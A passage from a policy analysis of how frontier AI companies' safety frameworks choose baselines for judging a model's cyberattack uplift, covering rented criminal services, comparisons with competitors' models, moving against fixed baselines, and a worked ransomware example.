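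Tier 2 improves on the High threshold by specifying who benefits. The ten-person ransomware group in SaferAI's model is a small organisation, and a realistic baseline for it must include rented ransomware. The governance framework also covers less severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Criminals with bought tools are more likely to cause harm on that scale without AI, so whether the baseline includes those tools matters more here.

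### What other companies count as available

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds that the industry body's members were using in January 2026. Williams and colleagues quote more wording from the same companies' frameworks. Google and Anthropic have since published new versions. None of the definitions below mentions criminal services, so the last column is an interpretation.

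| Company | What it compares a model with | Do illegal purchases count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Other publicly available research or tools" | Unclear; perhaps only services open to anyone |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its July 2026 table | Does not arise |
| Google | A world without generative AI | Probably, if the services don't use generative AI |
| Meta | Whether the attack would happen without this particular model | Yes, if taken literally |
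| Microsoft | "Currently available tools and information", including open models | Probably, including services that use AI |
| OpenAI | Existing bottlenecks (High); publicly available resources (part of Tier 1) | Probably for bottlenecks; unclear for public resources |

Amazon's phrase could cover ransomware programmes that are open to anyone who pays, but hardly those that admit only trusted applicants. Elsewhere, Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, which suggests it had free and legal resources in mind. A model crosses Amazon's threshold by helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The ambiguity matters little for this threshold, because such a person can't easily buy zero-days. It would matter much more for a threshold about ransomware or phishing.

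Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, meaning the scenario would not occur without it. If a gang could carry out the same attack by hiring people and renting tools, the model wouldn't be unique, even if it made the attack a hundred times cheaper. Two equally capable models from different companies would both pass, because attackers could use either. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta explains that this approach avoids attributing too much risk to a capability on its own. Meta judges its lower levels, high and moderate, by the amount of uplift. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the "uniquely enable" test in practice.

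Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest baseline. A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if its uplift leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, and a footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. This most naturally means that everything else, including criminal markets, stays in the baseline. But now that some sellers use AI, it is hard to find out what those markets would be like without it.

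Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. An earlier version mentioned the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", without specifying a baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons would be a useful model for a cyber threshold. It applies when an AI system lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This treats hiring as the realistic alternative to AI. A similar cyber threshold could apply when a model lets a ransomware affiliate do work that would otherwise require an experienced partner.

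Anthropic uses "otherwise" to mean in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes capable chatbots, unlike OpenAI's baseline of the world in 2021 and Google's baseline of a world without generative AI. The three companies could therefore find three different uplifts for the same model, even if they all measured it perfectly.

### Thresholds for beginners

Most of the cyber thresholds concern either a model that greatly helps people with little expertise or one that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled and well-resourced attackers might use AI, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception, because its highest level includes a model that enables an expert, well-funded attacker to carry out novel and effective attacks on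 hardened targets.

The Forum suggests that such attackers may get less immediate value from AI. That is likely for a state with a large stock of working exploits, but less so for a contractor like i-Soon, which could use AI to break into more inboxes with the same staff. A threshold for beginners would miss that extra harm, and one for autonomous attacks might too, since people could still direct the work.

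A company that wanted a threshold for skilled attackers would have to specify which tools those attackers already have. A government has its own tools and whatever brokers will sell it, neither of which is "publicly available". If the company used public tools as the baseline, it would count abilities the government has had for years as uplift from the model.

The Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for many beginners with a lot of help for one attacker. Buying cybercrime services makes this comparison harder, because a model might give the average beginner almost no help but still help the few who have found a reliable supplier attack far more victims.

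### Comparisons with competitors

According to Williams and colleagues, the frameworks of at least six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) allow comparison with other developers' models. In practice, a company may weaken its own safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

OpenAI has the most explicit conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to a competitor's model. It must rigorously confirm that the model is High or Critical and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

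Google considers competitors' models only after it has decided whether its own model has reached a threshold, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. A model can therefore be dangerous compared with a world without generative AI but still acceptable to release given the models already available.

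Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company would have to measure a competitor's model accurately, when it finds even its own hard to measure. It would have to know about safeguards that the competitor may be keeping secret. It would then have to show that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't raise the total risk. For misuse, this last step requires that:

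- attackers know about the competitor's model;
- they can easily switch to it;
- they gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The same conditions are a good test of whether a criminal service makes an AI company's safeguards pointless, and they are even harder to meet in this case. Attackers can't easily tell which services are genuine or join those that vet their customers, and they may gain a lot by using AI alongside the services they buy. The availability of ransomware for rent is therefore a poor reason to remove safeguards from a model that could guide an affiliate through a network.

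The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, seems to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to secure it. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use competitors as the baseline for its safety measures, including those against misuse.

### Should the baseline move?

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI. The choice makes little difference for the first capable model, because there is hardly any AI to include, but the two results diverge as more models appear.

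The main argument for a current baseline is that a company can only influence what happens next. If attackers already have an equally good tool, withholding a model deprives legitimate users of it and protects almost nobody. By the same reasoning, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats a downloadable model as adding minimal risk if it only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities. Anthropic makes a related argument about competition, that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

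The main argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases in risk add up. With a moving baseline, every model can look acceptable compared with the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer drops its safeguards and others follow to stay competitive. The open-weight framework recommends comparison with current tools, but it also warns that small increases can compound and advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

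But fixing the date of everything in the baseline would be a mistake. The share of LockBit's affiliates who received a ransom fell from 41% to 13% after the police operation. If a new AI model raised that share to 30%, it would be 17 percentage points higher than without the model, but a baseline from before the operation would show a drop of 11 points. A baseline with the exploits of 2021 would instead make almost any new model look like a great improvement, because defenders have since patched many of those flaws.

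A better approach is to exclude AI released after a certain date but use today's police pressure, software updates and criminal services, minus whatever AI has contributed to them. Google's footnote allows for this. OpenAI's phrase "tools available in 2021" doesn't clearly do so, but the ambiguity matters less in biology, where OpenAI uses the phrase for a threshold, because laboratory techniques don't get patched the way software does.

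Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk. The online essay *Marginal risk is BS* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The essay compares an AI developer to a biological laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic every month. Most people would want that laboratory closed, even if many other laboratories were equally careless.

In the comments on *Marginal risk is BS*, a reader argues that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. The response gives a counterexample with three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one developer stopped. Each developer could truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, and all three could use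 that as a reason to continue.

Cybercrime usually harms one victim at a time, so the marginal figures are less misleading than in this example. But the objection is right that a small marginal risk doesn't settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could argue that it made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. The objection is wrong to treat the marginal figure as useless, because a company that wants to know how much harm its safeguards will prevent has to ask what attackers would do if they couldn't use its model.

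### When the bought tools contain AI

Companies can exclude other AI models from the baseline and still include AI indirectly, through criminal services. If a ransomware operator uses a language model to sort stolen data for its affiliates, the sorting becomes part of the service they can rent. An assessor who compares the next model with "existing tools" will then count that sorting as part of the baseline.

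In an invented example, a rented ransomware service gives its customers a 20% chance of success before criminals have any AI. Developers then release models A, B, C and D in turn, each of which raises the chance by six percentage points. After each release, the operator builds the model's help into the service. A fifth model, E, is only as good as D. Every developer requires strong safeguards for a model that adds at least ten points.

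| Model | Chance with the service before release | Chance with the new model | Uplift over the current service | Uplift over the service without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 26% | 6 points | 6 points |
| B | 26% | 32% | 6 points | 12 points |
| C | 32% | 38% | 6 points | 18 points |
| D | 38% | 44% | 6 points | 24 points |
| E | 44% | 44% | 0 points | 24 points |

No model ever needs strong safeguards if the baseline is the current service, but every model from B onwards does if the baseline is the service without AI. If customers make 2,000 attempts a year and each success causes $500,000 of damage, annual damage rises from $200 million to $440 million. The developers of A, B, C and D can each report an increase of only $60 million, and E's developer can report none.

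Safety frameworks set their thresholds with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", not with a number such as ten points. The Frontier Model Forum says these words leave developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable. A vague threshold makes a moving baseline more of a problem, because a developer can easily decide that six points of uplift isn't significant, and the next developer can decide the same.

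The two uplift columns are linked by a simple equation:

uplift over the service without AI = uplift over the current service + increase that AI has already caused

For B, this is 12 = 6 + 6. For E, it is 24 = 0 + 24. If E's developer reports only the 0, readers won't learn that AI has more than doubled the criminals' chance of success. If it reports only the 24, readers may think that withholding E would return the chance to 20%, when customers would keep using the service they already have.

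With both figures, the developer and the government can see that safeguards on E would prevent little harm for now, and that they should look for the source of the other 24 points. If the service reaches an AI company's hosted model through resold accounts, the company can close those accounts. It would be odd for that company to treat the service as background when judging its next model, because it supplies part of the baseline itself. If the service runs on a downloaded model, no company can switch it off, which leaves police action and better defences.

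The zero also depends on the AI-equipped service staying available. If police seized it and customers could rent only an older service without AI, E would immediately give them 24 points of uplift. A developer that had released E without safeguards, on the grounds that criminals already had something as good, would then have replaced what the police took away. If both figures were reported, the developer could see this risk in advance.

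No framework described here requires a company to report both figures for cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework comes closest to a general rule. It requires the company to report the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards and to acknowledge when this risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument to continue, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

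Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that refers to risks from other AI systems. An argument that criminals can already rent what a model offers might therefore not count as one, even if the rented service has an AI model inside it. Anthropic could include such arguments by extending its rule for marginal arguments to any tool that attackers can already get, and by stating how much of the tool's usefulness comes from AI.
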